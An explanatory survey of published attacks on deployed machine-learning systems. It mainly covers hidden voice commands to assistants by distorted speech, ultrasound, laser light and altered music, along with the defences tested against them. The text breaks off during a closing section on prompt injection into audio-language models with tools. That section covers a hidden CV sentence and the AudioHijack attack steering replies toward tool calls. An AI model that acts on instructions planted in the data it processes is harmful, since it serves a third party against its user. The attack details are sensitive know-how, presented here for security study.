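# Security Evaluation of Deployed Machine-Learning Systems: Published Attacks on Voice Interfaces, Face Recognition, Toxic Comment Detectors and Video Annotation

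## What is an attack on a deployed machine-learning system?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For example, a model trained on enough recordings and their transcripts can transcribe new recordings. Companies build such models into voice assistants, face recognition services, detectors of abusive comments and services that label videos. A deployed system is one of these products or services in real use, including the model and everything around it. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the system behave in a way its operator did not intend, such as to unlock an account for the wrong face or let an insult through a filter.

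In many of these attacks, the attacker submits a sound, picture, comment or video through the same interface that customers use, without breaking in, and profits from the system's mistake. Specialists call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes them from ordinary computer attacks because they exploit the statistical way in which a model learns from data.

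### The system as a chain

A deployed machine-learning model is one part of a larger system. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of machine-learning security, describes a sequence in which sensors or data stores supply an input, software processes it, the model turns it into an output, and a person or another system acts on that output. Many models return only a score, so a separate step is needed in which the system accepts, flags or acts if the score is above a threshold. For example, when a bank checks a customer's face by phone, the camera is the sensor, and preprocessing software finds the face in the picture, crops it and scales it. The model then compares the result with a stored photograph and returns a similarity score. If the score is 0.83 and the bank's threshold is 0.80, the system accepts the customer and opens the account.

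An attacker can target any of these links. At the sensor, a mask or a printed photograph may be enough. Preprocessing matters because it discards information. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues) describes how a speech recogniser drops frequencies outside the human voice and stretches that are too quiet, cuts the rest into frames of about 20 milliseconds, and extracts the dominant frequencies of each frame before a model predicts the words. A sound can therefore keep what the recogniser uses while losing much of what a human listener needs.

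The model makes errors on inputs that any person would find easy. If the service shows users the score, an attacker can tell whether the last change to an input helped. A stricter threshold catches more abuse but also causes more false alarms, in which the system treats harmless inputs as harmful. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, an attacker only has to get just past it. An attacker can also exploit the action the system takes. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, pointed out that someone who causes an intrusion detector to make enough errors may force the administrators to switch it off, which would let later intrusions through without any disguise.

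*Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) lists nine points of attack on biometric systems, which identify people by face, voice or fingerprint. The attacks range from presenting a false face to the camera to altering a score or rewriting the database. Several require first breaking into the computer system. An attacker who can't do that is mostly limited to the early stages of the recognition process.

Fooling one model can be enough to evade a whole system. Gmail scans attachments for malware with a quick scanner that looks for known signatures, a model called Magika that helps to identify the file type, and a specialised scanner for that type that does the more computationally intensive analysis. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika rather than the specialised scanners. By changing 13 bytes per file, they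 fooled it in 90% of cases, so that a malicious PDF, for example, could be sent to a scanner for Windows programs. The 90% applies only to Magika, but they also worked with researchers at Gmail to demonstrate evasion of the whole pipeline as a proof of concept. Google has since deployed a hardened version of Magika, against which a well-resourced attacker must change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

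An attack can exploit the way a system combines its models, even when no single model is at fault. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and often found the flaw in the hand-written logic that combined the outputs of several models. More accurate models do not fix such a flaw. For instance, if one model fails to stop an invalid input, the models after it process data outside the range they were designed for. But chaining models also makes attacks harder. In these tests, even attackers with thorough knowledge of every component seldom succeeded on the first attempt.

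### Adversarial examples

The best-studied attack on the model itself is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered so that a model gives a wrong output while people still perceive what was there before. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, state the attacker's problem in one line:

> find X* such that F(X*) = y* and ||X − X*|| ≤ ε

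Suppose that someone wants to post the comment "you are an idiot" on a site with an automatic filter.

- X is the original comment.
- F is the system under attack, and F(X) is its output for that comment, here "abusive".
- y* is the output that the attacker wants, "acceptable".
- X* is the altered comment, perhaps "you are an idi0t".
- ||X − X*|| measures the size of the change. For pictures and sound, which a computer stores as lists of numbers, it is a distance between two lists. For a comment one can count the altered characters, and here the count is one.
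- ε (epsilon) is the largest change that the attacker allows, say two characters, because with more a reader might no longer see the insult.

F includes the filter's threshold. If the filter gives the original comment a score of 0.92 and blocks everything above 0.80, then F(X*) = y* holds once the altered comment scores 0.80 or lower, even if that score is still high.

The weak point of the formula is ε, a number that stands in for human perception. Hosseini and colleagues define it as the largest change that still lets an observer perceive the original content, but no distance measures that exactly. Some attacks need a different condition. Carlini and colleagues look for a sound that the recogniser transcribes as a chosen command but that a person would not recognise as speech. The sound need not resemble any original, so strictly it falls outside the definition above. With malware there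 is no human judge, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a file with a thousand altered bytes is as good as one with ten, provided that it still does its damage.

The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. The result surprised people because much stronger random noise did less harm. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when they were covered with noise so heavy that they were hardly readable. Changes about one sixteenth as strong, computed for that particular model, reduced its accuracy to zero. Such a computation typically uses the model's gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the model's error would grow if that pixel changed slightly. Random noise is less effective because most of it changes the image in ways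 that barely affect the error.

### Entry point, goal and access

Using an adversarial example to attack a finished model through its input is called evasion. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants or alters training data so that the model learns something false. A spammer evades a filter by rewording a message to get it past, and poisons the filter by feeding it misleading mail until it learns to accept spam. Barreno and colleagues saw a particular danger in systems that keep learning while in use, because an attacker can shift them gradually, which is hard to notice. Evasion is easier for an outsider, who only has to submit an input.

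An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular output, and untargeted if any wrong output will do. The difference is large for a service with many possible labels, because it is harder to get a video of a beach labelled "laptop" than to get it labelled anything except "beach". A filter with two possible outputs has only one wrong output for each input, so the two kinds of attack are the same. Older work uses "targeted" to mean an attack on a particular user or input, and Biggio and Roli (2017) warn of the confusion in *Wild Patterns*.

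White-box access means knowing the model's internals, such as the numerical parameters set by training. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs, called queries, and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box tests, which can look unrealistic, as a measure of what the worst possible attacker could do. Attackers do occasionally have this access. For example, Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail was running, so Nasr and colleagues could prepare their files on a copy.

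A black-box attacker still knows something about the target system. Biggio and Roli object to the term "zero-knowledge attack" because someone attacking a malware detector knows its task, can guess what kind of data it was trained on, and must know what kinds of changes to a program can affect its output. For example, adding code that never runs has no effect on a detector that analyzes programs' behavior as they run.

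For systems that use cameras or microphones, a further distinction is between presentation attacks and feed injection. A presentation attack shows the sensor something false, such as a mask, a photograph or a screen; ISO's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2017) adds that the attacker does so "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy". Feed injection replaces the sensor's signal with a prepared one, for example through software that poses as a camera. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* places the intrusion between data capture and signal processing, and notes that it threatens other biometrics as well as faces. Liveness checks test whether a living person is in front of the camera. According to Carta, injection is attractive because good liveness checks easily detect a screen, whereas an injected video is never shown on one and loses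 little or no quality.

The same divide exists for sound, which an attacker can play through a loudspeaker to a microphone or submit as a file. Physical attacks take more effort and work less reliably. In the video systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, an object that fooled the model in some frames failed in others. Attackers don't face this difficulty with comment filters and video-labelling services, because users submit text and files to them directly.

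### Attacking a system from outside

Without the model's internals an attacker cannot compute a gradient directly. Researchers have found three ways around that.

An attacker can search for an input that fools the system by querying it repeatedly. If the service returns a score, each query shows whether a small change moved the score in the wanted direction, and with enough queries the attacker can estimate the gradient. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) used a limited number of queries to attack Google Cloud Vision, a ready-made image-labelling service. Hiding the score makes the search harder but does not prevent it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the system's final decision. It starts with an input altered so heavily that the system already gets it wrong, then gradually reduces the alteration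 while keeping the output wrong.

An attacker can use a person's judgement, as well as the system's output, to refine an input. Carlini and colleagues distorted a recorded command and played it to a speech recogniser. They restored some detail if the recogniser missed the command, and distorted it further if a human could still understand it.

Whether a query-based attack works on a product depends on how many queries it needs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. That many might go unnoticed on a public labelling service, but a login that locks after five failures would stop the attack. Evtimov and colleagues recommend such lockouts for machine-learning systems generally.

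An attacker can also build a surrogate, a stand-in model under the attacker's own control, and rely on transfer, which occurs when an input made to fool one model also fools another. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to build a surrogate without the target's training data. They started with a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit, and used the target to label them. They could not label every possible input, because an input with M components that each take K values has K^M versions, and querying the target with random noise did not work. Instead, they trained a first surrogate on the few labels they had, moved each known input a small step in a direction that changed the surrogate's output, used the target to label the new inputs, and trained again. They did this to locate the target's boundaries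 between labels, which mattered more than the surrogate's overall accuracy. Then they made adversarial examples against the surrogate, with full knowledge of its internals, and sent them to the target.

A model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples crafted on a surrogate model. For models at Amazon and Google, the figures were 96.19% and 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that the surrogate need not be the same kind of model as the target. Papernot and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer because the gradients of the surrogate and target are correlated, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead the other. But when Szegedy and colleagues passed adversarial digits among six small models, the error on a model other than the intended one ranged from 2% to 87.1%.

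In the remaining approach, the attacker targets the preprocessing rather than the model, and uses chosen inputs to work out what it does. To save computation, a video service may analyse only some of a video's still images, or frames, which is called frame sampling. An attacker can submit specially made videos and infer from the labels which frames the service reads. Hosseini and colleagues did this with a Google service in 2017 and found that it read one frame per second. An attacker who controls the content of those frames can choose the labels, even if they are wrong for the video as a whole. A better model would not prevent this, because a person who saw only the sampled frames would choose the same labels.

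### From the laboratory to products

Concern about attacks on machine-learning systems is older than deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Biggio and Roli trace it to fake fingerprints that fooled biometric systems and to work from 2004 on spam filters, in which a few wording changes got a message past the filter while keeping it readable. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues classified attacks by whether the attacker influences training or only probes the result, how specific the attacker's aim is, and whether the attacker wants to slip something through or make the system useless. The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which tested only laboratory models, brought the subject to a much wider audience because it concerned the networks then setting records in image recognition.

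In 2016, Papernot and colleagues attacked models hosted by companies that kept the internals hidden. These models were closer to products, but the researchers had set them up for their own accounts, and the public did not rely on them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* distinguishes the Google service in those experiments, which trains a model on the user's own data, from Cloud Vision, which comes already trained on Google's data.

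Laboratory results can overstate or understate how vulnerable a deployed product is. The product may compress, crop or filter its input and so destroy a carefully computed change, or it may have a flaw outside the model that a test of the model alone would miss. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested transfer attacks on four commercial image services in 180 combinations of settings. The attacks did poorly on average, though some designs succeeded consistently, and only some conclusions from laboratory work held for the commercial services. The study needed new measures of success because a commercial service may return several labels at once, and these may not match the labels in the test data.

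Evtimov and colleagues add that most real attackers cannot make tiny, precise changes to a model's input and have no reason to limit themselves to such changes. Cruder methods are more likely and just as hard to stop. Theory also cannot replace testing. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the formal security proofs that parts of cryptography have, so defences are judged by experiment, and a new attack can defeat them.

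## How can a voice assistant be made to obey sounds its owner does not notice?

A voice assistant responds to whatever its microphone picks up, so anyone who can make a sound near it can try to give it commands. An owner who hears a strange voice tell it to unlock the front door can cancel the command or check the door. To go unnoticed, an attacker needs a command that the speech recogniser transcribes correctly but the owner either cannot hear or does not recognise as speech. Researchers have produced such commands by distorting speech, shifting it to ultrasound, sending it as light and mixing it into music.

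### What a recogniser keeps of a sound

Carlini and colleagues describe in detail how much of the sound Carnegie Mellon University's open-source recogniser, CMU Sphinx, discards. It splits the audio into overlapping frames of 410 measurements each. From each frame it computes 13 numbers, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which roughly summarise how much energy the sound has at different pitches. It subtracts a running average to cancel differences in volume, and adds 26 numbers that describe how the 13 are changing. Then it estimates which phoneme, or basic speech sound, each frame most probably belongs to, and looks for the most likely sequence of words.

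Because the 410 numbers in each frame are reduced to 13 coefficients, many different frames produce the same coefficients. Some of them sound like a human voice and others like static, but Sphinx cannot distinguish them. An attacker can therefore look for a sound that has the same coefficients as a command but does not sound like a voice. The attacker can also speed up the command. A phoneme in normal speech may last a dozen frames, but Sphinx can often recognise one from four, and people find speech that fast hard to follow.

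Adding noise to a command does not stop people from understanding it. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019), a successor to *Hidden Voice Commands*, draws on research into human hearing to explain why. People can pick out one voice among many and understand speech against background noise, but they are much worse at interpreting discontinuous or random sound. An attacker therefore has to distort the speech itself, in ways that make it unintelligible to people but not to the recogniser.

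### Distorted speech

Carlini and colleagues first did this without any knowledge of the recogniser's internals. They took a command spoken by a synthetic voice, computed its coefficients, and ran the calculation backwards to rebuild a sound from the coefficients alone, with some noise added. Since they did not know the settings of Google's recogniser, they tuned four of their own by hand, including frame length and the number of coefficients, until they had a sound that the phone still recognised as the command but a person no longer seemed to understand. A victim would not notice this trial and error, because it takes place before the attack.

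The researchers tested the commands on a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both running Google's recogniser, in a conference room of about 12 by 6 metres. The loudspeakers stood roughly three metres from the phones, which failed to identify any speech played from more than 3.5 metres away. The commands reached the phones at about 88 decibels, over background recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause at 73 decibels. To measure human understanding, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe the recordings of the commands. Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcript had the same meaning as the command.

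| Command | Phones, normal speech | Phones, distorted speech | People, normal speech | People, distorted speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |
| All three | 85% | 60% | 81% | 41% |

Each phone figure for a single command comes from 40 trials, and each human figure from between 260 and 456 transcripts. The averages combine a command on which the attack succeeded with one on which it failed. When "OK Google" was distorted, people understood it about a quarter as often, while the phones recognized it about as often as before. When "Call 911" was distorted, the phones failed to recognize it in most trials, while people understood it nearly every time.

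Carlini and colleagues wrongly believed that their "Call 911" command was unintelligible. They attributed the mistake to priming, since someone who already knows the words will hear them in a sound or fail to judge whether a stranger would. Americans may also know the phrase so well that they can recognize it from very little. Several rounds of testing on strangers would have exposed the problem, and an attacker could easily afford them.

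"OK Google" only wakes the phone, so an attacker needs a second phrase to do harm. Of the two the researchers tried, "turn on airplane mode" was the only one most listeners could not make out, and the phones recognised it less than half the time. But these listening tests probably overstate what an owner would catch. The listeners could replay each recording and earned an extra 20 cents for every correct transcription, whereas an owner may hear the sound once, while doing something else.

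The results were much stronger with white-box access. Carlini and colleagues attacked Sphinx, whose internals are public, and built the sound from scratch instead of distorting a recording. They worked out which phonemes the command needed, chose the coefficients that Sphinx would score highest for each one, and searched for a sound with those coefficients, using as few frames as possible.

The audio files worked when the researchers fed them directly into Sphinx, but failed when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone. One reason was that the sounds contained spikes too sharp for a loudspeaker's membrane to reproduce. The researchers changed their search to penalise such spikes, then played each attempt through a loudspeaker, recorded it, and used the difference between the intended and recorded sounds to correct the next attempt. The search ran unattended for 32 hours to produce "okay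 google, take a picture". Sphinx recognised the finished command in 82 of 100 playings, from half a metre away in a room with almost no background noise.

Of 377 human transcripts of these commands, only one had the right meaning. In a further test, the researchers placed a hidden command between two ordinary spoken phrases, and only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. So an attacker can hide a command from people almost completely, at least if the attacker knows the recogniser and the loudspeaker in advance. Sphinx was also an older design. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) objected in *CommanderSong* that most modern recognisers had replaced its statistical model of speech sounds with neural networks.

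Carlini and colleagues tested two defences that work on the sound itself. One is a filter that randomly discards part of the recording before recognition. Distorted commands are already hard for a recogniser to transcribe, so a small further loss can make them unrecognisable, while normal speech can lose some detail and still be understood. When the filter discarded 20% of each recording, the share of distorted sentences that Google's recogniser transcribed correctly fell from 41.74% to 7.49%, but accuracy on normal speech dropped by 14.35%. Discarding only 8% lowered accuracy on normal speech by about 1%, but the recogniser still transcribed 26.60% of the distorted sentences correctly, nearly two thirds as many as without the filter.

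The other defence is a classifier, a model that sorts recordings into normal and distorted speech. It caught 99.8% of distorted commands and raised false alarms on 0.2% of normal ones, but the same distortion procedure had produced both its training and test examples. It caught 69.3% of 51 commands from the white-box attack, none of which were in its training data.

Neither defence was tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The white-box commands were built only to fool Sphinx, so the 99.8% figure measures how well the classifier detects attackers who are not trying to evade it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that someone might design commands that survive both defences, although the filter's randomness makes this harder because the attacker cannot know which parts of the sound it will remove.

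### Ultrasound

Distorted speech may pass for noise, but people can still hear it. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) made commands inaudible by moving them above 20 kilohertz, the upper limit of human hearing. Voice devices filter out such high frequencies before they digitise a sound, but the attack exploits a flaw in the microphone and its amplifier, which come before the filter.

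An ideal microphone is linear: its electrical output is proportional to the incoming sound. A real one is slightly non-linear, and Zhang and colleagues model it like this:

> s_out(t) = A·s_in(t) + B·s_in(t)²

Here s_in is the incoming sound, s_out is the electrical signal, and A and B are constants that depend on the microphone. Let m(t) be the spoken command. The attacker transmits (1 + m(t))·cos(2πft), a tone at an ultrasonic frequency f whose strength rises and falls with the command. People hear nothing because all of the signal's energy lies near f. The squared term in the microphone's response is proportional to (1 + m(t))²·cos²(2πft). Since the square of a cosine averages one half, this contains the low-frequency part (1 + m(t))²/2, which expands to include m(t) at its original pitch. The filter removes the remaining ultrasound and passes on the command much as if someone had spoken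 it.

The recogniser receives something close to an ordinary recording of speech, so training it to understand speech better would not prevent the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 devices with seven recognisers, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, and succeeded on nearly all of them. They counted a success only if the device got every word right. In demonstrations, they made an iPhone start a FaceTime call, which would let an attacker listen to the room, and changed the navigation in an Audi.

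The range depended on the hardware. An iPhone 4s accepted commands from 175 centimetres and an Amazon Echo from 165, but an iPhone 5s only from 7.5. An iPhone 6 Plus activated at 2 centimetres but did not recognise the command that followed. The researchers measured these distances with laboratory equipment in an office with ordinary background noise. With a smartphone and a small amplifier, they reached 27 centimetres, which is close enough for someone walking past a phone on a table but not for someone outside the house. The attack also succeeded less often in louder surroundings. An Apple Watch carried out "turn on airplane mode" every time amid simulated office noise, but 80% of the time amid café noise and 30% amid street noise.

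Turning up the power can expose the attack, because loudspeakers are also non-linear and a strong enough signal makes the attacker's own loudspeaker produce the command audibly. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) reports that another team reduced this problem by dividing the signal among 61 loudspeakers, and achieved a range of 7.62 metres. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) describes a portable system that an attacker can aim by hand at a visible target, completing the attack within a minute.

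The most direct defence is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues cite the iPhone 6 Plus as evidence that manufacturers can build one. For existing microphones, they propose adding a circuit that recognises the ultrasonic signal and subtracts the command it carries. They also trained a classifier to detect the traces that the attack leaves in the recovered speech, mainly between 500 and 1,000 hertz. It correctly classified all 14 test recordings, seven from attacks and seven of ordinary speech, but that is far too few to estimate how often it would fail in a home. Every recording was of a synthetic voice saying "Hey Siri", and the test did not include an attacker trying to remove the traces.

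### Laser light

Light can carry a command much further than ultrasound. Sugawara and colleagues varied the brightness of a laser in step with a recorded command and aimed it at a device's microphone. The microphone produced an electrical signal as if it had picked up the sound. To find out why, they opened a microphone and lit its parts separately. Light on the chip that processes the signal had the strongest effect, probably because light creates small currents in semiconductors. When they covered the chip with opaque epoxy, the microphone still responded to light on its diaphragm, the thin membrane that normally moves with sound. They suspect the light makes the membrane vibrate.

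"Light Commands" tested laser attacks on 17 devices, including smart speakers, phones, a tablet and a thermostat. An attack counted as successful only if the device recognised four different commands, such as "open the garage door", three times in a row. At close range, with the beam exactly on target, this took 0.5 milliwatts for a Google Home and 60 milliwatts for a Samsung Galaxy S9. The legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States is 5 milliwatts. At that power, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus obeyed from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. Against phones, the attack reached only 5 to 10 metres, even at 60 milliwatts.

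These were favourable conditions, with the microphone facing the beam and the laser mounted on a tripod behind a telephoto lens. The researchers also tried a more realistic setup, aiming the laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill 75 metres away. The command got through a closed double-glazed window. The attacker needs a clear line to the microphone, though, and a phone in someone's hand would be difficult to hit. Success can also drop sharply with distance. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres and none at 27.

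Sugawara and colleagues suggest two ways to protect the microphone. A manufacturer can cover it with an opaque barrier that sound can travel around. A device can also compare the signals from its microphones, since sound reaches all of them while a narrow beam of light reaches only one. They implemented neither defence. An attacker might get around the comparison with a beam wide enough to cover the whole device, and they showed that a modified flashlight with such a beam worked from about 10 metres. Before publishing in November 2019, they shared their findings with Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook, as well as with makers of locks, cars and microphones.

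### Commands inside music

An altered song can reach many homes at once over the radio or YouTube, whereas lasers and ultrasonic loudspeakers have to be aimed at or brought close to a particular device. Television broadcasts have already set off assistants with plain speech. An altered song is also an adversarial example in the strict sense, unlike the commands that Carlini and colleagues made.

Yuan and colleagues built their songs with Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser that uses a neural network. Kaldi first estimates which units of speech a sound contains, then uses a language model to turn them into words. The researchers ran the song and the spoken command through Kaldi separately and compared the intermediate results. They worked out the minimum the language model needed to produce the command's text, then used the network's gradient to alter the song until the song's intermediate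 result included that minimum. To make the attack work over the air, they included a model of loudspeaker and background noise in the calculation. They preferred to keep the song intact even if Kaldi missed the command more often, because an attacker can repeat a two-second command throughout a song and needs only one success.

Kaldi recognised the commands in all of the more than 200 songs when it received them as files, and in 96% when a loudspeaker played them. The researchers also got iFLYTEK, a commercial Chinese recogniser used for voice input in apps such as WeChat, to recognise commands without knowing its internals. None of more than 200 listeners identified a command, but a person may notice that a song sounds strange without making out any words. Yuan and colleagues proposed two defences based on the same principle as the 2016 filter: disturbing the incoming sound or reducing its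 quality before recognition. Both were effective in preliminary experiments.

A song made for Kaldi will not necessarily work on a commercial product. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other physical systems, *Devil's Whisper* (2020) addressed this by using queries to build a surrogate of the target and pairing it with a stronger recogniser whose internals were known. A command that both models recognise is presumably more likely to work on the product than one made for either alone.

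Commercial speech recognisers are robust enough that attackers need to make larger alterations to the audio, which people hear. *Hearing Without Noticing* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier attacks with this problem. Only 10.78% of listeners thought audio from Ni-Occam sounded normal, and 46% could identify the hidden commands in audio from KENKU. Most earlier work tried to make the alteration as quiet as possible. Xu and colleagues argue that volume is the wrong measure because people ignore much of what they hear, so they tried to make the alteration uninteresting instead.

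Xu and colleagues first choose the music, or carrier, that will hide the command. A loud sound can mask a quieter one at a similar pitch, so dense electronic music hides much more than soft piano. For each command, an algorithm estimates how much sound each passage of music would mask at each pitch, and selects the passage that best covers the command. A second step adjusts the alteration made to the music. It keeps the alteration's acoustic features close to those of the command, so that the recogniser transcribes it, and penalises sharp, irregular peaks, which attract attention, in favour of a smooth texture that listeners tend to treat as background. They call this attention-diluted optimisation.

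The attack succeeded 100% of the time when played over the air to Gemini, Alexa and the Chinese assistant Doubao. KENKU also reached 100%, so the new method's advantage over it is concealment. Occam, a black-box attack from 2021, reached 77.78%. That is seven ninths, so the comparison may rest on as few as nine commands or trials. If so, the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because an attack with a true success rate of 72% would succeed in all nine about 5% of the time. Xu and colleagues report similar success with audio files sent to five commercial speech recognition services.

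The listening study is larger, with 200 participants. Of these, 55.6% took the physical examples for harmless audio, which *Hearing Without Noticing* reports as an improvement of over 20% on existing methods. Only 10.37% detected speech, compared with over 43% for the baseline. So almost half of the listeners noticed something wrong, but few realised that it was a voice. The real rate of detection may be lower, because people judging recordings listen more carefully than people who have music on while they cook.

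Other results from 2026 suggest that such success is still unusual. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes an attack that worked over the air with full knowledge of the model, but listeners still heard the alteration as noise, and the computation needed grew exponentially with the weight given to concealment. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that attacks which add noise directly to a recording often transfer poorly to black-box recognisers, and that defences increasingly stop them, but present a new attack that gets through.

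The web page *EvilHarmony* demonstrates stealthy audio attacks on Google Assistant, Doubao's voice input and an assistant on a Microsoft Surface Pro 9. Assistants that run on language models can also be attacked with sound that manipulates the language model itself, as in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026).

### Checking with the owner

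Some defences check whether the owner gave the command and leave the sound unchanged. In principle, they can stop a hidden command however it arrives. Researchers have tested several of them against attackers who knew about them, but did not test the 2016 filter and classifier or the ultrasound detector this way.

The simplest defence is for the assistant to beep whenever it accepts a command, which gives the owner a chance to undo it. Carlini and colleagues modelled mathematically whether an attacker could cancel the beep by playing the opposite sound wave at the same moment, and found it nearly impossible even under assumptions that greatly favoured the attacker. The beep doesn't help, however, if the owner is out or has learned to ignore it, as people do with many security warnings.

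Sugawara and colleagues found an easier way to silence an assistant, which is to inject the command "set the volume to zero" first. Some devices then confirmed later commands silently, while on others the volume only dropped to a barely audible level. The indicator lights still came on, and the researchers accept that an owner might see them.

A device can also ask a question before it acts. If the right answer is always the same, an attacker can include it in the hidden command. A random question is better, as long as the attacker's computer cannot understand it. Carlini and colleagues tested this with audio CAPTCHAs, which are distorted recordings that people should be able to transcribe and machines should not. They took 50 from each of two popular systems, and Google's speech recogniser perfectly transcribed more than half of one set and more than two thirds of the other. However, even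 a plain question may stop an attacker who uses a laser from across the street, because they may be unable to hear it.

Some assistants ask for a spoken PIN before they unlock a door. A PIN gives little protection unless the system limits wrong guesses. Alexa allowed three. With Google Assistant, the limit was up to the lock maker, and the popular August Smart Lock Pro had none. Sugawara and colleagues had a synthetic voice try the four-digit codes in turn, at about 13 seconds each, and the door opened when it reached the right one. Trying all 10,000 would take 36 hours. They also found that garage door openers often required no PIN.

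The remaining check is speaker verification, which tests whether the voice belongs to the owner. When Sugawara and colleagues examined phones from Apple and Google, the phones verified the speaker only on the wake phrase, such as "Hey Siri", and then accepted a command in any voice. Synthetic voices could also pass the check on the wake phrase. The researchers trained four phones and tablets on a woman's voice, then tried the 18 English voices of an online text-to-speech service, and every device accepted at least one. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues found that 35 of 89 synthetic voices woke an iPhone trained on a different synthetic voice. They also woke it with a wake phrase spliced together from pieces of other words, so an attacker could use a recording of the owner that did not include the wake phrase.

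Smart speakers did even less, because whole households share them. Google Home and Alexa speakers refused to let an unfamiliar voice buy things but allowed it to unlock doors. These tests date from 2017 to 2019, and the products may have changed. Attacks on speaker verification have continued. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) includes a 2023 attack that fooled both the identity check and a separate fake-voice detector when played through a loudspeaker. It was less effective when the detector used Wav2Vec2, a newer neural network for speech.

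Stricter verification would stop more of these attacks, but it would also reject more owners. Carlini and colleagues warn that people whose devices keep rejecting them have a reason to turn verification off.

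## What changes when the voice interface is a language model with tools?

A hidden command to an ordinary voice assistant works only if the recogniser transcribes it as that command. Newer assistants often have no separate recogniser and run on an audio-language model, which takes in sound directly and writes a reply. Many also have tools, such as web search, email or a calendar, which the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. People ask these assistants to summarise podcasts or take minutes of meetings, so the model routinely processes sound from strangers. An attacker can use such a recording to take control of the assistant.

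### How sound reaches the language model

*Voxtral* (2025), a technical report by the French company Mistral on two of its open models, describes a typical design. An encoder adapted from Whisper, OpenAI's published speech recogniser, converts the sound into 50 lists of numbers per second. An adapter condenses these to 12.5 per second and passes them to the language model, which represents text as similar lists, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The model predicts its reply one token at a time from all the preceding sound and text. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal works in much the same way, at the same rate of 750 tokens per minute of audio, according to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025).

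Mistral trained Voxtral both to answer typed questions about a recording and to respond directly to speech. For the second task, Mistral converted typed requests, including requests that call for a tool, into synthetic speech. A recording may therefore be material to analyse in one conversation and the user's instruction in the next, and it enters the model the same way both times.

Using a language model makes prompt injection possible, in which text or sound supplied as data acts as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. Programmers can fix a similar flaw in databases, SQL injection, by keeping instructions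 and data apart. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and David C thinks a complete fix may never exist.

Distorted speech and altered songs exploit transcription errors, so a more accurate recogniser would stop more of these attacks. Prompt injection does not depend on such errors, because a model can transcribe every word of a podcast correctly and still wrongly act on one of its sentences.

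### AudioHijack

Anyone listening to the podcast would notice a spoken instruction to email out their calendar. Meng Chen and colleagues introduce a concealed attack, AudioHijack, in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The attacker is a third party who can alter a recording but does not see or control what the user asks about it. They might publish a video that someone later uploads for transcription, or speak in an online meeting that an assistant is summarising. The attacker also needs white-box access to a model, which is realistic because many companies publish their models.

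AudioHijack does not hide a spoken instruction in the recording. Chen and colleagues instead alter the recording until the model's reply begins with words of the attacker's choice, such as "OK, search for funny Trump memes". Since the model predicts each token from the earlier ones, a reply that starts by accepting a task is likely to continue with the matching tool call. The method therefore works even on models that cannot follow spoken instructions. The search for the alteration minimises a sum of three terms:

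> L = L_adv + α·L_pen + β·L_att

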